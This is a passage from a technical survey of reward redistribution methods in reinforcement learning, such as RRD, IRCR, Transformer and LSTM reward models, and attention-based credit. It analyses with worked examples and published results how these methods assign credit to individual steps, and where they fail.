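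Ren and colleagues see the penalty as a useful regulariser, because many different sets of step rewards add up to the same return. Suppose a model's predicted rewards alternated between +5 and −5. Over 1,000 steps they would cancel out and add nothing to the full loss. With K = 64, however, the penalty would be about 366,000, the same as the full loss from getting the return wrong by 605 points.

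In the two-step task, a very weak penalty sets the undetermined number k to −¼, the same value the minimum-norm fit gives. RRD thus selects the flattest step rewards that fit the returns, and these may not be the true rewards.

This preference does not weaken with more data, because the variance penalty is part of the expected loss for every episode and so adds up along with the squared errors. A fixed ridge penalty stays the same size as episodes accumulate, so its influence shrinks.

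### Uniform redistribution

With K = 1, the model has to predict the whole return from one step. If all episodes have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the best prediction for a state-action pair is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[G/T\;\big|\;\text{the episode contains }(s,a)\big]$$

This amounts to splitting each episode's return equally among its steps (uniform redistribution), then averaging the shares each state-action pair receives to get its reward.

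Gangwani and colleagues had proposed nearly the same rule in 2020, without the division by T, under the name Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). In small tasks, the agent records, for each state-action pair, the returns of all episodes that contained it. It rescales the returns so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest is 1, and uses their average as the pair's reward. A simulated robot almost never visits the same state twice, so in robot tasks the agent stores each episode's return with every step of that episode. The rescaled return serves as the step's reward, and the network that estimates action values averages across similar states, so IRCR needs no reward model.

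Gangwani and colleagues illustrate the rule with a task of two choices, in which one of the four possible episodes returns 3 and the others return 1. If all four are equally common, both actions in the best episode average 2 and their alternatives average 1. Once the best episode makes up 70% of the data, its actions average 2.75 while the alternatives still average 1, so the rewards become more informative as the agent improves.

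Such averages can mislead because they ignore what else happened in the episode. Suppose that A is worth 1, C is worth 0.2, and B and D are worth nothing. The agent collects four episodes of AD, four of BC, and one each of AC and BD. The average return is 0.8 for episodes with D and only 0.4 for episodes with C, so D looks better than C even though it is worth less, because D usually occurs with A. Minimizing the full sum-matching loss avoids this mistake, because replacing D with C raises the return by 0.2 whether the other step is A or B.

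An agent that follows the averages chooses A and then D, and earns 1 instead of 1.2. It can recover only if it keeps trying C after A, and it needs more than 15 further episodes of AC before C's average exceeds 1. Gangwani and colleagues warn that guidance rewards can be "deceptive" in this way, although they did not see this in their experiments. They suggest combining IRCR with methods that encourage exploration.

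Despite this weakness, IRCR learned faster on the locomotion benchmark, with five random seeds, than three alternatives: soft actor-critic trained on the original late reward, a method that imitates the agent's own best episodes, and the Transformer reward model of Liu and colleagues. Combined with TD3, another algorithm that learns action values by TD, IRCR raised the average score from 235 to 2,981 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from −123 to 6,844 on HalfCheetah. The usual remedies for slow TD learning achieved much less. For example, soft actor-critic with updates that look ten steps ahead scored 626 on Hopper and −42 on HalfCheetah.

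IRCR also helped in two tasks where the score does not build up at every step. In one, a robot arm has to put a peg into a hole, and the reward depends only on the peg's final distance from the hole. IRCR scored 160, compared with 104 for the original reward and 90 for random actions. In the other, several rovers have to reach a point at the same time to earn a reward, and the algorithm learned faster with IRCR than without it. The rovers' episodes last only 100 steps, so each step's share of the return is ten times as large as in a 1,000-step episode.

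### One decisive step in a thousand

Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps and half of the episodes contain one event that earns a reward of 1. No other step earns any reward. Let the model assign a reward of b to each ordinary step and b + g to the event. The correct values are then b = 0 and g = 1.

In an episode without the event, all step rewards are equal and there is no penalty. In an episode with the event, the variance of the step rewards is 999g²/1000². Multiplying this by T² and by the sampling factor gives a penalty of λg², with λ = (1000 − K)/K. The expected loss is then

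$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-1000b-g)^2+\lambda g^2\Big]+\tfrac12(1000b)^2$$

and it is smallest at

$$g=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda},\qquad 1000b=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

With K = 64, λ is 14.625, so the gap in reward between the event and an ordinary step is 1/30.25, or about 0.033, instead of 1. The ordinary steps together receive about 0.48 in spurious reward. With K = 1, the gap is only about 0.0005.

The correct rewards have an expected loss of 7.3 because the estimated return varies so much between samples. A sample of 64 steps misses the event 93.6% of the time, which makes the estimate 0, and when the sample contains the event, the estimate is 15.6. A model that ignores the event and predicts ½ for every episode has a loss of 0.25, and the best fit is only slightly better at 0.24.

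The fitted model predicts a return of 0.52 with the event and 0.48 without it. These totals are off by almost 0.5, so the guarantee for approximate return equivalence only bounds the loss at 0.97, nearly the whole return available. The actual loss can still be zero. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, all policies collect the same background reward, so an agent that maximises the predicted total will still seek the event for the reward it adds.

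The background rewards matter once policies can change the length of an episode. Suppose the agent's way of triggering the event also ends the episode 70 steps early. At K = 64, it loses 70 background rewards of about 0.00048 each, or 0.034 in total, which is slightly more than the 0.033 it gains. A policy trained on these rewards would avoid the event and earn nothing. At K = 1, ending the episode two steps early is enough to cause this.

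The model's errors can also easily outweigh a small gap. If the predicted reward for some common posture is 0.0001 too high per step, an agent that holds the posture for 400 steps gains 0.04, which is more than it gains from the event. With the correct gap of 1, the error would have to be 25 times as large to match the gain from the event.

The gap shrinks further as the agent succeeds. If the event occurs in a fraction q of the stored episodes, the same calculation gives

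$$g=\frac{1-q}{1-q+\lambda}$$

At K = 64, the gap is 0.063 when one episode in a hundred contains the event, but 0.007 when nine in ten do. In the second case, ordinary steps appear mostly in successful episodes, so the model attributes most of the success to them. The full sum-matching loss would give a gap of 1 in both cases.

All of this assumes that the steps after the event look the same as any others, but in the key task the state shows whether the agent has the key. A model can therefore spread each run's return evenly over its steps. This fits both returns exactly and incurs no penalty, so its RRD loss is lower than the correct answer's at every K below T. The spurious credit in the corridor does little harm to an agent that also learns the values of states, since left and right turns receive the same credit. It even helps TD learning, because taking the key brings a small reward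 immediately and at every step afterwards.

### Reward at nearly every step

Smoothing does much less harm when many steps contribute to the return. For example, a robot's steps might be either fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. In half of the episodes, 75% of the steps are fast and the return is 750. In the other half, 25% are fast and the return is 250. The correct gap between a fast step and a slow one is again 1.

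Both this task and the event task follow the same formula. Let V be the variance between episodes in the share of rewarded steps, S the average variance within an episode of whether a step is rewarded, and w the sampling factor (1/K)(1 − (K−1)/(T−1)). The fitted gap, as a fraction of the correct one, is

$$\frac{V}{V+wS}$$

For the robot, S is three times V. For the event, S is about 2,000 times V, because success and failure differ in only one step out of 1,000.

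| Steps sampled (K) | Fitted gap, one event in half the episodes | Fitted gap, fast and slow steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.033 | 0.96 |
| 128 | 0.068 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

At K = 64, the model recovers nearly all of the difference between fast and slow steps, but almost none of the difference between the event and an ordinary step. A random sample of 64 steps gives a good estimate of a robot's speed, but it usually doesn't show whether a rare event took place. Even at K = 1, the robot gets a reward of 0.625 for a fast step and 0.375 for a slow one, which is a clear enough signal to learn from. This helps explain why a rule as crude as IRCR did so well on locomotion.

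### The locomotion experiments

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on locomotion tasks with one score per episode, using soft actor-critic to train the policy. They compared it with IRCR, RUDDER, and two methods that learn an auxiliary reward, one by imitating the agent's best episodes and the other by adjusting a bonus to improve the true return. They ran every method 30 times, compared with five times for Gangwani and colleagues. RRD generally learned faster than all the other methods and ended with better policies.

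The comparison with IRCR is the most informative because IRCR corresponds to K = 1. Ren and colleagues ran IRCR twice, once with Gangwani and colleagues' settings and once with their own RRD settings. Neither version did better than RRD overall, so tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

They also checked what the model had learned by plotting the reward it predicted for each of 1,000 steps, taken from the first million steps of training, against the distance the robot moved forward in that step. The two were highly correlated, as they should be if the model has recovered the hidden reward for speed. This is good evidence that RRD credits the right steps on this benchmark.

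Ren and colleagues compared sample sizes of K = 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Larger values generally did better, though the size of the effect varied by robot. Going beyond 64 made little difference except on HalfCheetah. This fits the table, where most of the gap for fast and slow steps is already present at K = 64.

HalfCheetah stands out because its episodes never end early, while other robots' episodes can end when the robot falls. A sample of 64 steps covers most of a 100-step episode. The sampling factor is about 0.006 for an episode of that length and 0.015 for a 1,000-step one, so the model smooths short episodes less.

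Each update used 256 steps regardless of K, so it covered 256 samples at K = 1 but only two at K = 128. A larger K therefore weakened the smoothing but also reduced the number of returns in each update. The benefit of weaker smoothing may be larger than it appears in these results.

**Removing the penalty.** The variance penalty can be estimated from the sampled steps themselves, so Ren and colleagues also trained a version that subtracts it. For each sample, this version subtracts

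$$\frac{T(T-K)}{K(K-1)}\sum_{t\in I}(\hat r_t-\bar r)^2$$

from the squared error, where r̄ is the average reward of the sampled steps. On average, this gives exactly the full sum-matching loss. On most robots, the version without the penalty learned more slowly and ended with worse policies.

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations. The penalty may discourage the model from predicting erratic rewards that happen to add up correctly. It may also stabilize training, because estimates from random samples vary less when the step rewards are similar. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since the corrected version still uses random samples and removes the penalty only on average.

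Lin and colleagues got poor results with 999 cuts, a version that used the exact sum-matching loss without sampling steps. This supports the first explanation, but only weakly, because their network differs from that of Ren and colleagues.

**Atari games.** In a smaller test with five runs per method, Ren and colleagues applied RRD to four Atari games and gave the agent only the final score. They used K = 32, although a game of Pong can last more than 20,000 steps. RRD outperformed all the other methods on three games but did worse than IRCR on Road Runner, possibly because IRCR does not have to train a reward network on images.

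These results are harder to reconcile with the event example. With 20,000 steps and K = 32, the fitted reward for a single event that occurs in half the episodes would be less than a thousandth of its true reward. But an Atari score usually comes from many events, and their frequency differs a lot between good and bad games. Each event may also be visible over many frames. Both make Atari more like the running robot example than like a task with one decisive step.

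### Later variants

Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, replace the single number for each step with a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that depend on the state and action. To train the prediction for step i, they draw random rewards for all the other steps, subtract them from the return, and treat what is left as the observed reward for step i. The loss for that step is

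$$\log\sigma_i+\frac{(\tilde r_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

where r̃ᵢ is the leftover reward. If every σ is fixed at 1 and the other rewards are set to their means, this reduces to the ordinary sum-matching loss.

Substituting the definition of r̃ᵢ shows that the difference r̃ᵢ − μᵢ equals the error in the predicted return of the whole episode, plus random noise from the other steps. Apart from the noise, it is the same for every step of the episode. So although Xiao and Jiao describe σ as the model's uncertainty about a step, a large σ indicates that the step occurs in episodes with hard-to-predict returns, and the step's own reward may be clear. In practice, the model gives less weight to such episodes.

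Unlike RRD, this loss does not penalise differences between the mean rewards within an episode. In the event example, a mean of 1 for the event and 0 for everything else fits both returns exactly, so the loss does not favour a smaller gap. However, each update has to evaluate every step of the sampled episodes, which RRD was designed to avoid.

Xiao and Jiao compared their method only with RRD at K = 64, on six robot-control tasks, and reported faster learning and better final policies on most of them. They attribute the gains to dependencies between steps, citing a correlation between one step's reward and the next of 0.92 on Hopper and 0.54 on HalfCheetah. This explanation is doubtful because the mean reward in their model depends only on the current state and action, as it does in RRD. Successive rewards on Hopper could be similar simply because successive states are. Xiao and Jiao did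 not test tasks such as Reacher, where the correlation is 0.01, so the gains may come from reading whole episodes or from the lack of smoothing.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) criticise both IRCR and RRD for assuming that every step contributes equally to the return. IRCR does assume this, but RRD only penalises unequal rewards, by an amount that depends on K. Tang and colleagues studied tasks that give one score per segment instead of one per episode, and found that existing methods performed worse as the segments grew longer. Longer segments make every kind of return decomposition harder, so this result does not show how much of the decline is due to smoothing.

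How well random subsets work for human ratings depends on how people arrive at a score. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses the RRD loss to divide one rating among the parts of a conversation. But Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, cite psychological studies in which people gave a few remarkable moments of an experience disproportionate weight. A passenger might rate a drive mainly by one near miss, which a random sample of moments from the drive would probably leave out.

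## Sequence models and returns that are not simple sums

The reward models in RRD and ordinary least squares score one state and one action at a time, and some returns don't fit any such model. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms and can take a key in each. The episode ends when it leaves the second room, and returns 1 if the agent has both keys and 0 otherwise. The state shows which room the agent is in but not what it carries. Write a₁ and b₁ for the rewards for taking and leaving the first key, and a₂ and b₂ for the second. A perfect fit needs

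$$a_1+a_2=1,\quad a_1+b_2=0,\quad b_1+a_2=0,\quad b_1+b_2=0$$

Adding the first and last equations gives a sum of 1 for the four rewards, but adding the middle two gives a sum of 0 for the same rewards. So no Markov reward can satisfy all four equations, however many episodes the agent collects.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward depends on history. Adding unserved requests to the state would make the reward Markov, just as adding the keys to the state would in the two-room task.

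### What an additive model learns about two keys

If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit gives each key 0.5 and adds a constant of −0.25.

| Keys taken | Return | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The 0.5 is a key's average effect. Taking a key raises the return by 1 if the agent also takes the other key and by 0 if it doesn't, and in these data it takes the other key half the time. More generally, let x and y be 1 if the agent takes the first and second key, and 0 otherwise. If it takes them independently with probabilities p and q, the best fit is

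$$xy\;\approx\;-pq+q\,x+p\,y$$

The error of this fit is (x − p)(y − q), which averages zero given what the agent does with either key alone. Each key's credit therefore equals the probability of taking the other one. If a new policy never takes the second key, taking the first adds nothing to the return, but a model fitted to the old data still assigns it a credit of 0.5.

This matters when fetching a key carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 for the first key and 0.3 for the second. The return is then 0.1 for fetching both keys, 0 for fetching neither, and −0.3 for fetching only the second. The fitted model gives the first key a net value of −0.1 and the second +0.2. An agent that follows the model therefore fetches only the second key, which is worse than fetching neither.

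New episodes can correct this. If the agent now always takes the second key and still tries the first occasionally, a model refitted to the new episodes gives the first key a credit of 1, more than enough to make it worth fetching. But if the agent has almost stopped taking either key, both credits are close to zero, and neither key seems worth fetching.

### History-dependent rewards and last-step collapse

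A history-dependent reward can represent the two-key return. It can give 1 for taking the second key when the agent already has the first, and 0 otherwise. It can also give 0.5 for taking the first key, then +0.5 for taking the second or −0.5 for leaving it. This second scheme is an optimal redistribution for an agent that takes each key half the time.

The same freedom lets the model fit any return at all. Choose any rewards for all steps but the last, and let the last step pay the remainder:

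$$\hat r_T=G-\sum_{t<T}\hat r_t$$

Because the last predicted reward can depend on the whole episode, it can make up the difference between the return and the sum of the earlier rewards whenever the episode determines the return. If the earlier rewards are all zero, the last step receives the entire return. This *last-step collapse* fits the returns perfectly but leaves the agent with the delayed reward it started with.

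Sum matching leaves far more undetermined for history-dependent rewards than for Markov rewards. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions at each, the state shows only the step number, and the data contain every possible episode. Sum matching still leaves nine numbers undetermined for Markov rewards, one between each pair of neighbouring steps, compared with 1,022 for history-dependent rewards, one for every partial history of one to nine steps.

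History-dependent models also rule out a useful inference. In the earlier task with choices A or B and then C or D, the returns of AC, AD and BD no longer determine the return of BC, because the reward for C can depend on whether A or B came before it.

Only the network or extra training signals can protect against collapse. RUDDER's LSTM, for example, also trains on its predictions at intermediate steps. A model trained only to match sums lacks such a signal, but in locomotion it may avoid collapse because a reward for current speed is easier to learn than a final reward that summarises 1,000 steps.

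### Why a step reward should not depend on the future

Liu and colleagues let each step reward depend only on the steps so far. Their reason is that a policy-gradient update can then ignore rewards that came before an action, as in the corridor example. For a reward r̂ₖ computed from the steps up to k, and an action at a later step t,

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=0$$

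Once the history up to step t is known, r̂ₖ is a fixed number. The remaining factor averages to the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

This argument fails when a reward depends on later steps. Suppose a model assigns a reward of 1 in the first room whenever the agent goes on to take both keys, and assigns nothing in the second room. Every total is correct, but no reward follows the choice in the second room, so the usual update never makes the agent more likely to take the second key. If the model instead assigns the 1 in the second room, both choices get a noisy signal that the agent can still learn from. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, when a reward depends on several steps, the update has to apply it to every action up to the latest of them.

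Their reward model starts with a small network that turns each state and action into a vector. A Transformer layer then combines this vector with those of earlier steps, producing hₜ. A further layer computes a number zₜ between 0 and 1, meant to measure the step's importance, and the step reward is

$$\hat r_t=w\cdot(z_t h_t)+b$$

where w and b are learned. The model trains on the sum-matching loss, using one store of recent episodes and another of the highest-scoring episodes so far.

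Liu and colleagues trained policies on these rewards with PPO, adding a correction for the model's prediction errors. They ran five random seeds for 5 million steps each on simulated robots that received only a final score.

| Robot | PPO, final score only | Cross-entropy method | PPO with learned step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 97 | 1,462 |
| Walker2d | 266 | 205 | 3,217 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 426 | 2,209 |
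| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | about 96,000 | 82,579 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 17 | 135 |

Learned step rewards improved PPO on all five robots. The cross-entropy method, which tries many random policies and searches near the best ones, did better on Humanoid-Standup. It compares only whole-episode scores, so it doesn't need to assign credit to steps. Liu and colleagues took its results from an earlier paper, so the training conditions may have differed.

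These results don't show that a reward model needs memory. On Walker2d, Liu and colleagues also tried an LSTM and a memoryless network that takes one step at a time as input. Both beat PPO without step rewards, and the Transformer did best. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Transformer is easier to train than an LSTM. The memoryless network should be able to approximate the simulator's walking reward, which is given step by step, so the Transformer's advantage probably has little to do with remembering distant events.

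### ARES and step rewards from attention

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, don't require the step rewards to add up to the return. Their method, ARES, trains a Transformer to predict the return from a complete episode. At the final position, attention gives each step t a weight αₜ and a vector vₜ, and adds up the weighted vectors. If F stands for the rest of the network, the prediction and the step reward are, in simplified form,

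$$\hat G=F\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t v_t\Big),\qquad \hat r_t=F(\alpha_t v_t)$$

To get the reward for one step, ARES sets the weights of all other steps to zero and runs the rest of the network again. It leaves the step's own weight unchanged because Holmes and Chi expect that weight to carry information about the step's contribution.

If F were a plain sum, the step rewards would add up to the predicted return. But F is nonlinear, and the method could fail completely in the two-key task. Suppose each key adds ½ to the input of F, and F(m) = max(0, 2m − 1). The network then predicts all four returns correctly, but each key on its own gets a reward of zero because F(½) = 0.

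If credit were instead measured by removing one key from a successful episode, each key would get a credit of 1, because the prediction falls from 1 to 0 whichever key is missing. The two credits would then add up to 2. A Shapley value averages a key's effect with and without the other key, which gives each key ½.

ARES stores its rewards in a table with an entry for each recorded state and action. During training, the agent receives the reward from the nearest entry. So although the Transformer reads whole episodes, the agent trains on a Markov reward. In the two-key task, it would get the same reward for taking the second key whether or not it had the first.

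Holmes and Chi tested ARES on three small tasks and five simulated robots. They trained each robot with both soft actor-critic and PPO, for a total of 13 combinations of task and algorithm. They ran each combination ten times with a small set of episodes from an agent acting at random, and ten times with episodes from an agent during training, many of them poor and a few expert.

With data from trained agents, ARES came close to the performance of immediate rewards in ten of the 13 combinations. It did poorly on HalfCheetah with both algorithms and on Swimmer with PPO. With random data, it did better than the delayed reward in seven combinations, about as well in four and worse in two. The random data are the more useful test, because an agent given only a final score may never produce expert episodes.

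The random data for HalfCheetah consisted of only two episodes, so the Transformer had just two returns to learn from. That can't fully explain the weak results on this robot, since 5 million steps from a trained agent didn't produce good results either.

Holmes and Chi compared ARES with two methods that learn from demonstrations, but not with RRD or IRCR, so it is unclear whether ARES improves on other return decomposition methods. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that only its practical results justify it.

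CliffWalking, one of the small tasks, shows what can go wrong without correct totals. An agent walks across a grid to a goal, and Holmes and Chi added a reward of 100 for reaching it. If a learned reward is positive anywhere else, the agent can collect it forever by going back and forth. They report that shaping methods based on an LSTM had this problem.

### Episodes as labelled bags

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add up step rewards as usual but give the reward model a memory. *Multiple instance learning* means learning about individual items from labels on whole bags of items. Here the bag is an episode, the items are its steps, and the label is its return. The predicted return is

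$$\hat G=\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

where the hidden state h is the memory and the function δ updates it after each step. The memory can represent something missing from the state, such as a key. It can also represent a change in the person giving the scores, such as a worse mood after an earlier mistake.

In one of their five tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns 1 for every step in a treasure zone, provided it has already visited a zone with a key. The state contains only its position. Early and colleagues compared four models by their mean squared errors on new episodes, averaged over ten runs:

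| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts returns, with rewards from differences | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that outputs a reward at each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step also fed directly to the output | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicts returns had the lowest average error in returns, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. It is trained only on its prediction at the end of an episode. Early and colleagues calculate its step rewards as differences between successive predictions, as in RUDDER, but training never involves these differences, which probably explains why they are poor. The models that output rewards directly did much better. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.03, for rewards that are either 0 or 1.

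This is good evidence that a sequence model can recover hidden step rewards without assigning the whole return to the last step. But the hidden rewards come only in the treasure zone, so a perfect model assigns no reward for collecting the key. The agent still has to learn that the key leads to later rewards.

Early and colleagues add the memory h to the state that the agent sees, so the agent can tell whether it has the key. Agents without this information did poorly even when they received the true rewards. Across the five tasks, the model in the last row gave the best results with learned rewards. On two tasks, its agents outperformed agents given the true rewards and the true memory.

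One of these tasks was a modified Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with that model learned to hover reliably. Early and colleagues suggest that the model's memory was easier to learn from than the true step count, and that some errors in its rewards may have helped guide the agent.

They also swapped some return labels between episodes of the four simpler tasks. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before this model did as badly as the memoryless model did with correct labels. A program supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the models would fit human ratings.

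### Weighted sums

People may also judge an episode mostly by a few moments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, represent this by scoring a clip of behaviour as

$$\text{score}=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on the steps up to t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. A person chooses the better of two clips, and the model is trained to predict that choice from the difference between the clips' scores.

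The weights depend on steps that haven't happened yet, so Kim and colleagues drop them when they train a policy and use only r̂ₜ. This can reverse the ranking of two clips. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two rewards of 0.7 with weights of 0.5 each. The first clip scores higher with the weights (0.9 against 0.7), but the second scores higher without them (1.4 against 1). A model that predicts human choices well can therefore still train the agent towards behaviour that people didn't choose.

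This didn't prevent good results. Kim and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 of their own comparisons for most tasks and trained policies on existing data, with eight runs per task. The table shows average scores over four data sets in each group:

| Tasks | True rewards | Markov reward | LSTM, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
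| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in both its network and its weights, so the table doesn't show which helped. Another experiment suggests that the weights were not essential. The Preference Transformer still performed strongly when a program chose clips by their unweighted sum of rewards.

The benefit of history is clearer in a task where the Hopper robot has to do two backflips in each jump, so the reward has to depend on how many rotations it has completed. With 300 comparisons, an agent trained on the Preference Transformer's reward learned the double backflip, while an agent trained on a Markov reward did not.

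In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang and colleagues apply a similar weighted model to numerical scores for segments of an episode. The weights add up to the number of steps, so giving every step a weight of 1 produces an ordinary sum. They tested three other ways of turning hidden step rewards into a score, with segments of 5 to 500 steps.

One of them squares each step reward, keeping its sign, and adds up the results. The squared rewards are still Markov rewards, so an additive model can fit them exactly, although Tang and colleagues present this as a departure from simple sums. Another squares the total, again keeping the sign, so the value of a good step depends on the rest of the segment.

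The third, called Max, gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. For a segment of n steps, it is

$$n\sum_t\frac{e^{3r_t}}{\sum_j e^{3r_j}}\,r_t$$

If every step in a 25-step segment earns 1, the score is 25. If one step earns 2 and the rest earn 0, the score is about 47, although the plain total is 2.

The weighted model outperformed the other methods in most of these tests, which used three runs each. With ordinary sums, it did about as well as the best of them. Methods that assume equal weights did much worse on Max, as expected. But the weighted model also beat them on the sum of squares, which equal weights can represent, so its advantage cannot come only from being able to represent more kinds of returns.

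**Attention over rewards.** Tang and colleagues also designed a model for what they call bagged rewards, where each score is an ordinary sum over a segment. It computes a preliminary value vⱼ for each step and then mixes these values:

$$\hat r_t=\sum_j\alpha_{tj}v_j$$

The weights αₜⱼ for each step t add up to 1 and can fall on both earlier and later steps. The model can reproduce a different reward for each step if every step attends mainly to itself, but all the rewards become the same if every step attends equally to the whole segment. The total is correct in both cases, so the model can shift to uniform redistribution without increasing its loss. Its rewards can also depend on later steps, which Liu and colleagues warn against.

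This model did better on average than RRD and IRCR over six runs on segments of varying length, with gaps and overlaps between them. On the four-legged Ant, with segments of 25 to 200 steps, it scored 5,123, compared with 2,272 for RRD and 369 for IRCR. On Hopper the difference was small, 3,500 against 3,353 for IRCR. Removing attention to later steps reduced performance, as did removing a second training task in which the model predicts the next state. In one Hopper episode with segments of 100 steps, the predicted rewards followed the trend of the true ones. The feared problems of uniform rewards and harmful dependence on later steps therefore did not appear in these tests, where every step earned a hidden reward.

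**Fixed shares.** *EBaReT* (2025), a method for automated bidding, divides each segment's reward R according to a separately trained network's score dₜ for each step:

$$\hat r_t=R\,\frac{e^{d_t/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\beta}}$$

The step rewards always add up to R, even if the scores are meaningless. If an episode has two steps with scores of 2 and 0, and β = 1, the first step gets 88% of R. A large β makes the shares nearly equal, and a small one gives almost all of R to the step with the highest score.

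Splitting a joint effect may also be unnecessary. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) considers a health app that makes several activity suggestions a day, which together affect one daily measure of the user's commitment to being active. It uses a causal graph from experts to construct states that contain the relevant history. The equivalent in the two-key task would be to record in the state which keys the agent has. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then handle the joint effect.

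### Do attention weights show which steps mattered?

Attention weights don't necessarily measure importance, though researchers often present them that way. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.9 to a corridor step with a value of 0, and a weight of 0.1 to taking the key, with a value of 10. Its prediction is 1, and all of it comes from the key. If all steps have the same value, any weights that add up to 1 give the same prediction, so the data can't determine the weights.

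A large attention weight may also fall on the wrong step. In a Transformer with several layers, the vector for a late step can already contain information about earlier ones, so a model may attend to a step in the corridor because its vector contains information about the key.

Published examples vary in how well they deal with these problems. Liu and colleagues plotted attention for Hopper and found that it rose and fell with the robot's movements and was higher for jumps than for landings. Anything a network computes from the robot's posture is likely to follow the same rhythm, so this is weak evidence that attention identifies the important steps. Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for two clips of a robot in a maze. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal in one clip and when it flipped over in the other. Both events plausibly affected the person's judgement,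 but nobody altered them to see whether the judgement would change.

Tang and colleagues provide a better test, because the scoring formula determines the true weights. In Ant, with segments of 25 steps, the learned weights stayed near 1 when the score was an ordinary sum and peaked at the steps with the highest hidden rewards when the score was Max. At least in the example they plotted, the model learned this feature of the scoring rule from the scores alone.

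Even perfect weights of this kind measure only how much a step's own reward counts towards the score. Suppose an awkward step lets the robot make an excellent jump ten steps later. Under Max, the jump gets a large weight and the awkward step gets a small one. In the key-and-door task, the true weight would likewise fall on opening the door.

Some methods limit the damage from misleading weights by adding their rewards through potential-based shaping, so bad weights may slow learning but do not change which policies are best. One such method, from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), uses attention to spread a reward over text. Another is the earlier SECRET, which, according to the same paper, uses the attention weights of a model that predicts the sign of the reward.

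A more direct way to examine a reward model is to change the episode and see how the model's output changes. Early and colleagues did this in a task where an agent charges a battery before entering a treasure zone, and a higher charge earns more reward per step there. They wrote episodes in which the agent charged for the right length of time, charged for too long, or moved in and out of the charging zone. In each case the model's memory tracked the charge, and the rewards it predicted in the treasure zone rose with the charge. The researchers could make these checks because they had written the reward rule and knew the correct response.

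## Events that predict success without causing it

A reward model can credit a step just because it is common in successful episodes. Suppose half of the stored episodes come from a skilled agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and half from an unskilled agent that succeeds 20% of the time. The skilled agent makes a useless movement in 90% of its episodes, and the unskilled agent makes the same movement in 10%.

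| Agent | Flourish | Share of episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Yes | 45% | 80% |
| Skilled | No | 5% | 80% |
| Unskilled | Yes | 5% | 20% |
| Unskilled | No | 45% | 20% |

The flourish doesn't affect either agent's success rate. But nine in ten episodes with a flourish come from the skilled agent, so the success rate in episodes with a flourish is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Without the flourish it is 0.26, and over all episodes it is 0.50. A method like RUDDER, which sets each step's reward to the change in predicted return, therefore gives the flourish +0.24 and its absence −0.24.

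The prediction of 0.74 is correct for these data, but the credit is spurious because the flourish only reveals which agent is acting. Statisticians call this *confounding*, meaning that a third factor, here skill, affects both the event and the outcome. More episodes would remove the prediction errors that cause spurious rewards in RUDDER, but here they would only make the estimate of 0.24 more precise.

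A single agent can produce the same mixture. Its stored episodes come from poor early policies and better later ones, so any habit it picked up as it improved will predict success. Differences in starting conditions can also make a behavior predict success, if the agent behaves differently when the task is easy.

Like RUDDER's prediction errors, the 0.24 does not bias an agent that sums all later rewards, but an agent that relies on immediate step rewards learns to make the flourish.

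### When regression on all the events helps

Suppose that the agents differ in only one respect that matters. Later in the episode, the skilled agent grips a tool firmly and the unskilled one grips it loosely. A least-squares fit that includes both events gives

$$\text{predicted success}=0.2+0.6\times\text{firm grip}+0\times\text{flourish}$$

The flourish loses its credit because of the 10% of episodes in which the two events don't go together. In those episodes, skilled agents that skip the flourish succeed 80% of the time, while unskilled agents that make it succeed only 20% of the time.

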